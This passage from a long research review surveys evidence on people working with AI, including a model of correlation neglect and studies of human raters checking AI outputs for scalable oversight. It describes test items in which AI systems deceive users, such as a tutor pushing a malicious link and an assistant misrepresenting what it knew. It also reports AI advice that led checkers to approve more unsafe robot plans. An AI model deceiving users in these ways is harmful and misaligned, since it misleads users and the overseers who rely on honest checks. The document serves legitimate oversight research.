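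Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun designing experiments to achieve complementarity. But the benefit of people working with AI over people working alone hardly changed between 2020 and 2022. Their combined performance relative to the AI alone changed much more, from 0.21 below to 0.82 above. Researchers may simply have moved to tasks on which the AI was weaker than the people. If so, the shortfall should return as the AI improves.

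### What the referees objected to

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the first version of the paper covered only 25 studies, all recent. The researchers expanded it to 74 after one referee asked for a wider range of years. Another referee disliked the term "weak synergy" for an improvement over unaided work, since Google and PowerPoint improve people's work too, so the researchers renamed it "augmentation".

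The most important objection, from a third referee, was that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, severe mistakes, which average accuracy doesn't measure. The referee also suspected that researchers favour tasks that AI does well, which would make the combination of people and AI look worse.

Suppose an AI alone makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, including five severe ones that each do as much harm as 50 ordinary ones. With a human reviewer, there are 120 mistakes, but only one is severe. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, yet total harm falls from the equivalent of 345 ordinary mistakes to 169. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this point and recommend measures that account for the harm different errors do. Their data can't show how often reviewers prevent severe mistakes, so the objection limits what we can conclude from the average but doesn't establish that human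 review is worthwhile.

### Language models and the newer evidence

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the exercise for generative AI in their 2026 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, a small audit for so large a project.

| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
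|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row doesn't establish that the shortfall has grown, because the intervals overlap and the newer figure rests on only 54 experiments. Without eight unusual ones, the figure is −0.20. The row does partly answer the objection about old systems, since the same pattern appeared with a different kind of AI. But AutoAnalysis included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones.

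As before, people gained more over their unaided work when the AI was better at the task than they were. Giving the human and the AI separate parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. AutoAnalysis also found that crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, which suggests that experiments with crowdworkers may understate what professionals gain.

The closest evidence on experts is *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone in the studies that measured both. Their documentation improved, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

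In one exception, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they must have done more than copy its answers.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies from the first meta-analysis. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

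With feedback, humans and AI together scored 0.12 higher than the better of the two alone, and without it they scored 0.17 lower. Neither difference was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with the combination scoring 0.30 higher with feedback and 0.31 lower without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people find out when that has happened.

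No study in the set randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Professionals can't count on getting feedback. A radiologist who clears a scan may learn years later, or never, that she missed a cancer.

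## Why accurate advice can hurt, and where the two crossovers fall

A hospital can't use the averages from the pooled experiments to work out how good an AI must be before it helps a particular radiologist, or before it would do better without her. The model by Amin and colleagues gives a formula for both points. It describes one expert estimating one number, which is far simpler than any real job but makes the model simple enough to follow from start to finish.

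It begins with the identity from the first section, in which the benefit of assistance equals the value of the new information in the AI's output minus the loss from misusing it.

The benefit is the expert's average error without the AI minus her average error with it. The value of the new information is how much the AI's output would improve a perfect reasoner's answers, given what the expert already knows. The loss from misuse depends on how far her actual answers are from the perfect reasoner's.

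The identity holds exactly for squared error and some related measures. Anyone could divide up any experiment's result this way afterwards, so the identity alone predicts nothing. Amin and colleagues' predictions come from their assumptions about the AI's evidence and the expert's mistake.

### Precision, overlap and correlation neglect

In a hypothetical example, an expert estimates a house's value with an AI's estimate available to her. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its average squared error, so doubling the precision halves the average squared error. When someone correctly combines independent estimates, the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of their precisions.

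The model uses three precisions. τ0 is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the house, such as typical prices in the town. τH is the precision of the expert's own evidence. τA is the precision of the AI's evidence and also the measure of the AI's capability.

Evidence comes in small pieces of equal value, such as the floor area, the state of the roof or a recent sale next door. *Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the expert already has. If the AI has three pieces and the expert has two of them, λ is about 0.67.

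An expert with correlation neglect overlooks the overlap between her information and the AI's, as the radiologists reading chest X-rays seem to have done. If each has three pieces of information and two are shared, she thinks she is averaging six pieces, but there are only four, and she counts two of them twice.

Overlap in evidence can completely change what a second opinion is worth. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. After one positive opinion, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two that rest on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the AI only rereads the doctor's test result and always reaches her conclusion, the chance is still 6.5%, while a doctor who neglects the overlap believes it is 83.1%.

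A more capable AI's evidence doesn't necessarily overlap less with the expert's. If each new version draws more pieces of evidence at random from the same pool, it gets new and familiar evidence in the same proportions, and λ hardly changes. But λ can change if the AI gets a new kind of data or if experts start looking at different things.

### The formulas

The *loss* here is the average squared error, so lower is better.

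- Unaided expert: 1/(τ0 + τH)
- AI alone: 1/(τ0 + τA)
- Assisted expert: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

T is the total precision the assisted expert thinks she has, and 1/T is the loss she would expect. The other term is the penalty for overlap, which arises because the AI gave her less new information than she thinks and because she gives the shared evidence too much weight. With no overlap, the penalty is zero and she reasons perfectly.

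The first crossover is the point where the assisted expert's loss equals the unaided expert's:

τA = (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1)

If λ is below one half, this is negative, so there is no first crossover and even a very weak AI helps. Above one half, the expert already knows most of what the AI offers, and a weak AI does more harm than good. The crossover also rises with τH, so a better expert needs a better AI to benefit.

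The second crossover is the point where the AI's loss equals the assisted expert's:

τA = [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ

As overlap rises, the first crossover rises and the second falls, so the range in which the expert and AI do best together shrinks. The range disappears when λ reaches ½ + τH/(2(τ0 + τH)).

### A worked example

Suppose τ0 and τH are both 1 and λ is 0.67. The first crossover is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68, and the second is about 1.10. Complementarity is possible because λ is below its limit of 0.75. The table gives the losses for three AIs and, for comparison, the losses of a perfect reasoner who has both the expert's evidence and the AI's estimate.

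| AI's precision (τA) | Unaided expert | Assisted expert | AI alone | Perfect reasoner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.769 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

In the first row, T is 2.3. The assisted expert's loss is 1/2.3, or 0.435, plus a penalty of 2 × 0.67 × 0.3/2.3², or 0.076, for a total of 0.511. This is impairment, because her loss alone is slightly lower, at 0.500. At 1.0 she does better with assistance than either she or the AI does alone, which is complementarity. At 1.4 she does better than she would unaided but worse than the AI alone.

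The identity explains why. At 0.3, the AI's new information is worth 0.009, but she loses 0.020 by misusing it. At 1.4, the information is worth 0.085 and the loss from misuse has only doubled, to about 0.04, so the AI helps her. But a perfect reasoner who combined her evidence with the AI's would do only 0.002 better than this AI alone, and she loses much more than that through her mistake in combining them.

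The impairment is only about 2%, and 0.3 is close to the worst case for this amount of overlap. Even with complete overlap, the assisted expert's loss under the formula is never more than 12.5% above her unaided loss. An experiment with a few dozen experts could easily miss an effect of 2%. So if correlation neglect is the only problem, many impairments may look like no effect.

Keeping τ0 and τH at 1 and changing the overlap gives three different patterns.

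| Overlap (λ) | First crossover | Second crossover | Who does best as the AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low) | None | 1.55 | Assisted expert, then AI alone |
| 0.67 (intermediate) | 0.68 | 1.10 | Unaided expert, then assisted expert, then AI alone |
| 0.85 (high) | 1.40 | 0.90 | Unaided expert, then AI alone |

With high overlap, the AI overtakes the assisted expert at 0.90 and the unaided expert at 1.00. The crossover at 1.40, where assistance would start to help, cannot be reached, because an AI that precise with 85% overlap would have to share more evidence with the expert than she has. So in such work AI assistance never helps her, however good the AI gets.

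The table also suggests a way to improve assistance without making the AI more accurate. If an AI with a precision of 1.0 had an overlap of 0.45 instead of 0.67, the assisted expert's loss would fall from 0.482 to 0.433. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI to predict what experts miss.

### What changes when the expert distrusts the AI

The expert's one mistake in this model is giving the AI's evidence as much weight as independent evidence would deserve. That wasn't the most common mistake in the medical experiments. The kidney doctors gave GPT-5's advice too little weight and kept many wrong answers after it had shown them the right ones.

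The same team added distrust to the model in a later paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It covers yes-or-no decisions in which the expert may give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. The formulas differ slightly from those above, but there are again two crossovers.

Distrust lowers both crossovers. With 90% overlap, an expert who neglects the overlap but otherwise trusts the AI fully starts to benefit when its evidence is 0.80 times as strong as hers. If she gives it half the weight, she starts to benefit at 0.60. With 50% overlap, the AI alone overtakes the assisted expert when its evidence is 1.62 times as strong as hers if she trusts it fully, and 1.41 times if she gives it half the weight. Distrust therefore protects her from a weak AI that repeats what she knows, but also keeps her from making full use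 of a strong one.

Performance suffers more if the AI is more capable, as WebWire's copy of MIT's press release about this work says (*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*), but only up to a point. For example, an expert might be right 76.0% of the time alone, neglect a 90% overlap and trust the AI fully. By the paper's formula, her accuracy falls to 75.1% as the AI's evidence reaches 0.29 times the strength of hers, then returns to 76.0% when the ratio reaches 0.80.

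Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a set of experiments in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first, then consulted either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| | Assisted worker | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
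| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Across both groups, workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% without assistance to 82.4% with it. GPT-4o was past the second crossover. Llama was close to that crossover, since chance could explain the small difference in accuracy between Llama alone and the workers who used it.

The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight a perfect reasoner would. Their evidence overlapped little with the AI's, by an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little to count twice. The data ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't establish how much of it they allowed for. The best evidence that experts count evidence twice still comes from the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists and the AI read the same image.

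So the second crossover came early in ChatBench mostly because workers distrusted the AI. In the model, if an expert is right 76% of the time and neglects a 7% overlap, the AI alone overtakes her at about 98% accuracy when she trusts it fully, but at about 84% when she gives it 28% of the weight.

Trusting the AI more doesn't always help. Kong and colleagues simulated workers who chose between their own answer and the AI's using only their stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the simulated workers followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and accuracy rose to 87.7%. With Llama, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Unlike the simulated workers, the real ones could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

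The participants were crowdworkers answering test questions, many of which they couldn't answer alone. A specialist and a medical AI rely on more of the same evidence than GPT-4o and someone guessing at a physics question do, so overlap may matter more in expert work.

### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it must eventually do better alone than with an expert. This follows from their formulas only if the expert never learns to use the AI better and the AI can get enough evidence to pass the second crossover.

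The expert in the model makes the same mistake with every new version. If she learned to allow for the overlap, she would move towards the last column of the worked example, where the loss is never higher than the AI's. Some indirect evidence suggests that people can learn this. Berger and colleagues found that combined results were better in studies that gave people feedback as well as explanations. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), it is unclear whether this applies to language models.

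The other condition concerns what evidence the AI can get. Suppose the surveyor notices a smell of damp, which is in no database. If all the evidence available to the AI has a total precision of 1.0, the AI can become as good as she is but can never reach the second crossover at 1.10. The assisted expert then stays ahead permanently, even if she keeps counting shared evidence twice. A damp sensor could give the AI the missing evidence, though. The evidence available to AI has grown over time, and the model sets no limit on that growth.

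Even a perfect reasoner's contribution can become too small to matter. At 1.4, she lowers the AI's loss by less than half a percent. At about 1.49, the AI has every piece of evidence she has, so she adds nothing. A perfectly rational expert never makes the AI's answer worse, but that alone is a weak reason to pay for one.

### Why no fixed rule can guarantee a gain

If experts combine evidence badly, a hospital could have a computer combine the expert's and the AI's probabilities by a fixed rule, such as averaging them. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe in every situation.

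The theorem assumes that the human and the AI are both *calibrated*, meaning that of all the cases to which either one gives a 60% probability of yes, the answer is yes in 60%. The rule uses only the two probabilities, with no information about how the human's and the AI's predictions relate to each other, and always gives the same answer for the same pair. Any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one.

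An invented set of 100 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Expert's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 20% | No |
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | No |

The expert gives a 60% probability of yes in 25 cases, and the answer is yes in 15 of them. She gives 20% in the other 75, and the answer is yes in 15 of those. She and the AI are both perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 75 of the 100 cases. But a rule that follows whichever is more confident answers no in all 30 cases where they disagree, and gets only 60 of the 100 right. Averaging their probabilities also gets 60 right.

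Someone with a record of past cases would notice that whenever the two disagree here, the answer is yes. Using that fact alone would bring the score to 90. The perfect reasoner in Amin and colleagues' model knows such facts, but the rule doesn't take them into account.

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, not how often combining fails. Averaging may work well in most real jobs, but the theorem means a hospital can't know this without checking the doctors' and the AI's answers on the same cases.

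Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A rule can safely let the AI decide everything except cases where the human is certain, or the other way round, because a calibrated party that is completely certain is always right. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the other party might know better in those cases.

*Error correlation* measures how strongly two decision-makers tend to be wrong on the same cases. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that when error correlation is above some critical level, no rule based on the two decision-makers' answers and their confidence in them can beat the better decision-maker alone.

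Suppose a human and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of cases, and someone who always picked the right side would score 96%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on only 6.4% of cases, and the same person would score 83%. According to Guo and colleagues, the remaining disagreements tend to be cases where neither has much evidence, so confidence is a poor indicator of which one is right.

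The proof assumes that the strength of each side's evidence follows bell curves of equal width, and that the two sides never discuss a case, though a conversation could produce an answer neither had thought of. In data on people and AI models classifying images, pairs below the critical level gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance.

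The word "impossible" is probably too strong. In the model by Kong and colleagues, which also uses bell curves, a perfect reasoner gains something at any level of overlap unless the AI already has all the human's evidence, but the gain is very small. If two equally good partners are each right 76.0% of the time and share 90% of their evidence, combining them perfectly gives about 76.6%, an improvement few hospitals would notice. Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the critical level applies only when both sides are barely better than guessing, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether its radiologists are above or below that level.

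Neither result rules out complementarity when the expert looks at the case itself. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) argues that complementarity depends on each side catching the other's errors case by case, using whatever information the situation offers. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. A rule whose only inputs are two probabilities cannot use that information.

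In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much more accurate than the doctors, the doctors corrected it less, which could make complementarity fail. The second crossover can therefore come early without double counting, too.

### Which earlier results the model explains

The chest X-ray experiment unsurprisingly fits best, since it was one of the reasons for assuming correlation neglect. Overlap was presumably high, and a reasonably accurate AI made no difference on average.

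The studies of prostate scans, brain tumours and kidney cases also fit the general picture, with the assisted expert performing between the unaided expert and the AI. The cause was mostly underreliance, so explaining these results requires the version of the model that includes distrust. But the studies are a weak test of the model, because none of them measured overlap and any sufficiently large misuse of the advice would produce the same order.

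In the yes-or-no version, an expert who trusts the AI fully and ignores a complete overlap loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The management consultants lost about 14 points with GPT-4 on the clothing-brand case. They chose among three brands, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for double counting alone to explain.

A loss of that size requires an AI that sounds much surer than it should, or an expert who gives the AI more weight than its evidence justifies. Kong and colleagues' model allows for an expert who trusts the AI too much, but it rules out an overconfident AI by assuming that the AI accurately reports how strong its evidence is. GPT-4 violated that assumption when it wrote a clear and persuasive case for the wrong brand, as did the false ratings in the mammography experiment.

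METR's programmers need a different explanation again, because what they lost was time, which the model leaves out.

Suppose, in the worked example, that reading the AI's output takes time worth 0.02 in the same units as the loss, or 4% of the unaided expert's loss. The first crossover rises from 0.68 to about 1.04, because the AI's advice must now also make up for the reading time. The second falls from 1.10 to about 0.99, because the expert spends no time reading when the AI works alone. The second crossover now comes before the first, so complementarity disappears. Including reading time can also create a first crossover where overlap is low and the original model has none.

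The model also keeps τH fixed, so it can't describe a doctor whose own skill changes after months of working with AI. And it measures error against a right answer, which stories and press releases don't have.

In chess, the order of events resembles the intermediate pattern, but the centaurs' lead owed so much to opening preparation that information overlap probably doesn't explain it.

Finally, the model gives a single answer about who should handle a whole type of work, but the best answer may differ from case to case. In the chest X-ray experiment, the same software was below the first crossover when its prediction was uncertain and above the second when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent.

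## People checking models that are better than they are

Companies that build AI pay people to check its output. A rater might mark an answer as accurate, or decide whether a transcript shows an AI system deceiving its user. The company uses these judgments to train the model, test it or stop it doing harm. AI can do much of this checking too, often more accurately than the raters. A human check is then worth paying for mainly where it catches an error the AI check would miss, and a rater's average accuracy is a poor measure of how often that happens.

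Suppose an AI checks 1,000 answers and judges 900 of them correctly. A reviewer who copies its verdicts also scores 90% but contributes nothing. Another reviewer works independently and judges only 850 correctly, but these include 60 of the 100 that the AI got wrong. She also disagrees with the AI on 110 answers that it judged correctly, so her work helps only if someone can tell which disagreements she is right about.

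Using AI to help people supervise AI is called *scalable* or *amplified oversight*. Two studies from 2026 measured how many of a model's errors people can correct, and how AI help affects those corrections. The teams overlapped, so the studies are not fully independent.

### Four more right answers in 952

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered science problems, long stories and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. More than 420 crowdworkers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. The researchers set aside one source on which the model was right 98% of the time, because that left people almost nothing to correct.

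On the 952 questions reserved for testing, the model alone was right on 68.9% and a majority vote of the raters on 49.9%. One way of combining them used the raters' answer only where the model's confidence was low and the raters' was high. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the model alone. The researchers estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

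The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%, nine points more than the model alone. Combining the raters and the model gained less than half a point.

Xu and colleagues then tried helping the raters on the questions where the model was least confident. In *top-2 assistance*, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. On 122 test questions, this help raised individual raters' average accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone was right on 37.7%.

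But the model already had the right answer to 46 of those questions, and the raters' accuracy on these rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Their accuracy on the 76 that the model got wrong rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from raters adopting the model's correct answers. A company that already has the model's answer learns nothing when a rater repeats it. Top-2 assistance at least didn't reduce the number of model errors that raters corrected, although they adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right.

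The team also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass on those it was unsure about. This failed on all 17 test questions about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the task into ten questions about things like weeds and how to deter cats, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

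### Corrections and spoiled answers

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) focused on judgments that matter for safety, such as whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected answers to 3,957 items from 416 crowdworkers and treated the most common answer among three raters as the verdict of a human committee. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was only slightly better than these human checkers, at 65.3%.

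| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, a share that Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. On another 15.5%, the risk, Sonnet was right and the committees were wrong. Always taking the committee's answer would therefore lower accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 62.5%. A perfect selector would overrule Sonnet only where the committee could correct it, and would score 78.0%.

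Some of the corrections are what a developer would want. In one set of tasks, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. The committees correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet wrongly called deceptive, and made the opposite mistake on only two. On one group of robot tasks, the committees refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused two that the committees accepted.

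However, a perfect selector also gets credit for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would give the right answer to half of the questions the model gets wrong, so a perfect selector choosing between a coin flip and a model that is right 65.3% of the time would score about 83%. Roughly half of the items in the study had only two possible answers. The 78.0% is therefore an upper limit, and probably well above what anyone could achieve with the information the raters had.

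The human committees' errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. This suggests that a person may be a more useful second checker than another model, but guessing could also explain some of the difference, because random mistakes reduce overlap.

### Help that made people agree with the model

Shi and colleagues tested an improved version of subtask help, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model stated the purpose of the check, split it into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these and had to supply the rest. Committee accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, slightly above Gemini's solo score of 63.4%, so the result meets the usual definition of complementarity.

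But committee accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong.

| Right answers per 1,000 items | Unaided committee | Committee with subtask help |
|---|---|---|
| Where Gemini was wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Where Gemini was right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| Total | 625 | 645 |
| Perfect selector between committee and Gemini | 766 | 714 |

With the help, the committees gave 72 more right answers where Gemini was already right and 52 fewer where Gemini was wrong. Their total number of right answers rose by 20, but the number of Gemini's errors they could correct fell by about 40%.

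Showing raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, although seeing alternatives should in principle help people notice such errors.

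In one of these cases, a user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic". The assistant chose one that made sense only if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the argument that the assistant was telling the truth, and two of the three assisted raters accepted this argument.

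Whether the lost corrections matter depends on how the human answer is used. If the committee makes the final decision and all errors do equal harm, 645 right answers are better than 625. If the committee's job is to check Gemini, the lost corrections matter because it now approves 52 more errors per 1,000. A developer who trains on those judgments will reward the errors, and one who treats the committee's agreement as independent confirmation commits correlation neglect. The committee's remaining disagreements with Gemini were a little more reliable. When exactly one side was right, it was the committee in about 48% of cases without help and 54% with it.

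The errors that people miss with assistance can also be the dangerous ones. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with subtask help, and 81.2% with three suggested answers. Accuracy on the safe plans went up with assistance.

These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of random assignment, so the assisted raters may have differed from the others. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided. The assistants couldn't search the web, but the models used for comparison could on the factual and cultural questions, so some raters got worse advice than the model's own score suggests.

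A few of the official answers are also doubtful. Assisted raters seemed to have followed a wrong verdict of "suspicious" on one transcript, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found the data theft the model had described. Still, the fall was large and appeared with both kinds of help and both models, so it most likely reflects some real loss of corrections.

The raters in both studies were crowdworkers, and specialists should correct more errors in their own field. They might also resist bad advice better, though the radiologists who followed planted errors in mammography are a reason for doubt. The models were all well below the frontier by the time the later study appeared. The later study also sought tasks that models found hard, and rejected several because models already scored above 90%. A current model would leave people fewer errors to find in ordinary checking work.

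### Why confidence doesn't show who is right

A developer could keep the raters unaided and try to pick out their useful corrections afterwards. The obvious method is to route by confidence, keeping the model's answer when the model is confident and using the human's when it isn't. One way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question five times and count how often it gives the same answer.

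Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that scored best on the test items, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. On the pooled test items, their best rule for Sonnet and unaided committees reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect selector.

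For this to work, a model has to be less confident when it is wrong. When one right and one wrong answer from the same model were paired at random, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. In the earlier study, GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception transcripts was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling can correct a model that is generally too confident, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model's confidence doesn't already differ between them.

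The model was confident in many of the errors that people could have corrected. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the committee was right, so the router kept Sonnet's answer. A router that used the question's text instead of confidence missed many of the same cases. Both routers missed the same 59% or so of the available corrections across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, but only 3% to 4% across the other five.

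Low confidence is also a weak signal because a question that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the rater. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and the majority answer of unaided raters was right 35.2% of the time. Handing those questions to people would have made the results slightly worse. With Gemini, one of the routers that Shi and colleagues trained chose the AI every time and missed all 418 corrections in the test set. Always choosing the AI is reasonable when a router can't identify the disagreements in which the humans are right.

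Better models will make the selection harder. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items, and unaided committees are still right on 36% of the items the model gets wrong and 78% of those it gets right, as they were with Gemini. In 1,000 items, they would correct the model 18 times and replace a right answer with a wrong one about 210 times. A router would have to find those 18 corrections among nearly 230 disagreements. The errors that a better model still makes may also be harder for people to see.

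### Evidence without a verdict

Handing the AI's least confident judgments to people has improved accuracy in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided crowdworkers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers. Using the crowdworkers' answers for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

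The AI's confidence was useful here because people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about, possibly because the crowdworkers could look things up. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high.

Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's output. Those who saw its verdict and reasoning were right on 86% of the uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. They did significantly worse than unaided raters on the uncertain sentences that the AI had got wrong, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

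Other raters saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, with no verdict. Where the AI was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, a smaller gain over the unaided 71.3%. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% and unaided raters scored 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. So this help improved accuracy where the AI was right, and raters still corrected its errors about as often as they did unaided. They still had to decide for themselves which conclusion the quotations supported. Search results without selected quotations made no reliable difference in either case, nor did a debate in which the AI argued for both answers.

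Routing the uncertain sentences to raters with this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, but practice may explain part of the improvement. Many of these raters could have taken part before, and the pool was getting better. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing the uncertain sentences to them without AI help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. Help that suits beginners can evidently hinder experienced raters. By this later round, the evidence gave no reliable benefit, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than working unaided.

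It is also easier to supply evidence about a factual claim than about whether a conversation is deceptive. Nobody can look up whether a trading agent's report was honest. An AI could point to the relevant lines of the transcript without interpreting them, but neither of the 2026 studies tested that.

### Critiques of code

An AI can also help a reviewer by listing possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to critique code from ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, so this study comes closest of these to testing experts. Some reviewers wrote their own critiques, while others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

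Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors without it, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though unaided contractors included the fewest.

These reviewers removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms, but it is less clear that they still caught the bugs it missed. They often deleted comments but added them less often, and the study didn't separately measure how many of the missed bugs they found. A reviewer who starts from a full page of comments may see her task as approving them. As in Skitka's flight simulations, it is easier to question an alert than to notice that one is missing.

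Even so, critiques can reveal errors that people would otherwise miss. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Other people re-rated answers that had been rated flawless, without seeing critiques, and marked only 6% as similarly poor. CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, so the two groups weren't quite comparable, but the difference is large.

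### Asking for the human's judgment first

Reviewers can't copy an AI's verdict if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced overreliance, and Shi and colleagues suggest trying it for oversight. None of the oversight studies described here tested it, so the most relevant evidence comes from medicine.

The kidney doctors gave their own diagnosis before seeing GPT-5's suggestions. They almost never dropped a right answer for a wrong suggestion, but they kept about half of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected. No group in that trial saw the suggestions first, so answering first may not have been the reason. The trial of the redesigned GPT-4 interface did vary the order. Participants who answered first did not get higher final scores, but the scores don't show how many of the AI's errors each group corrected.

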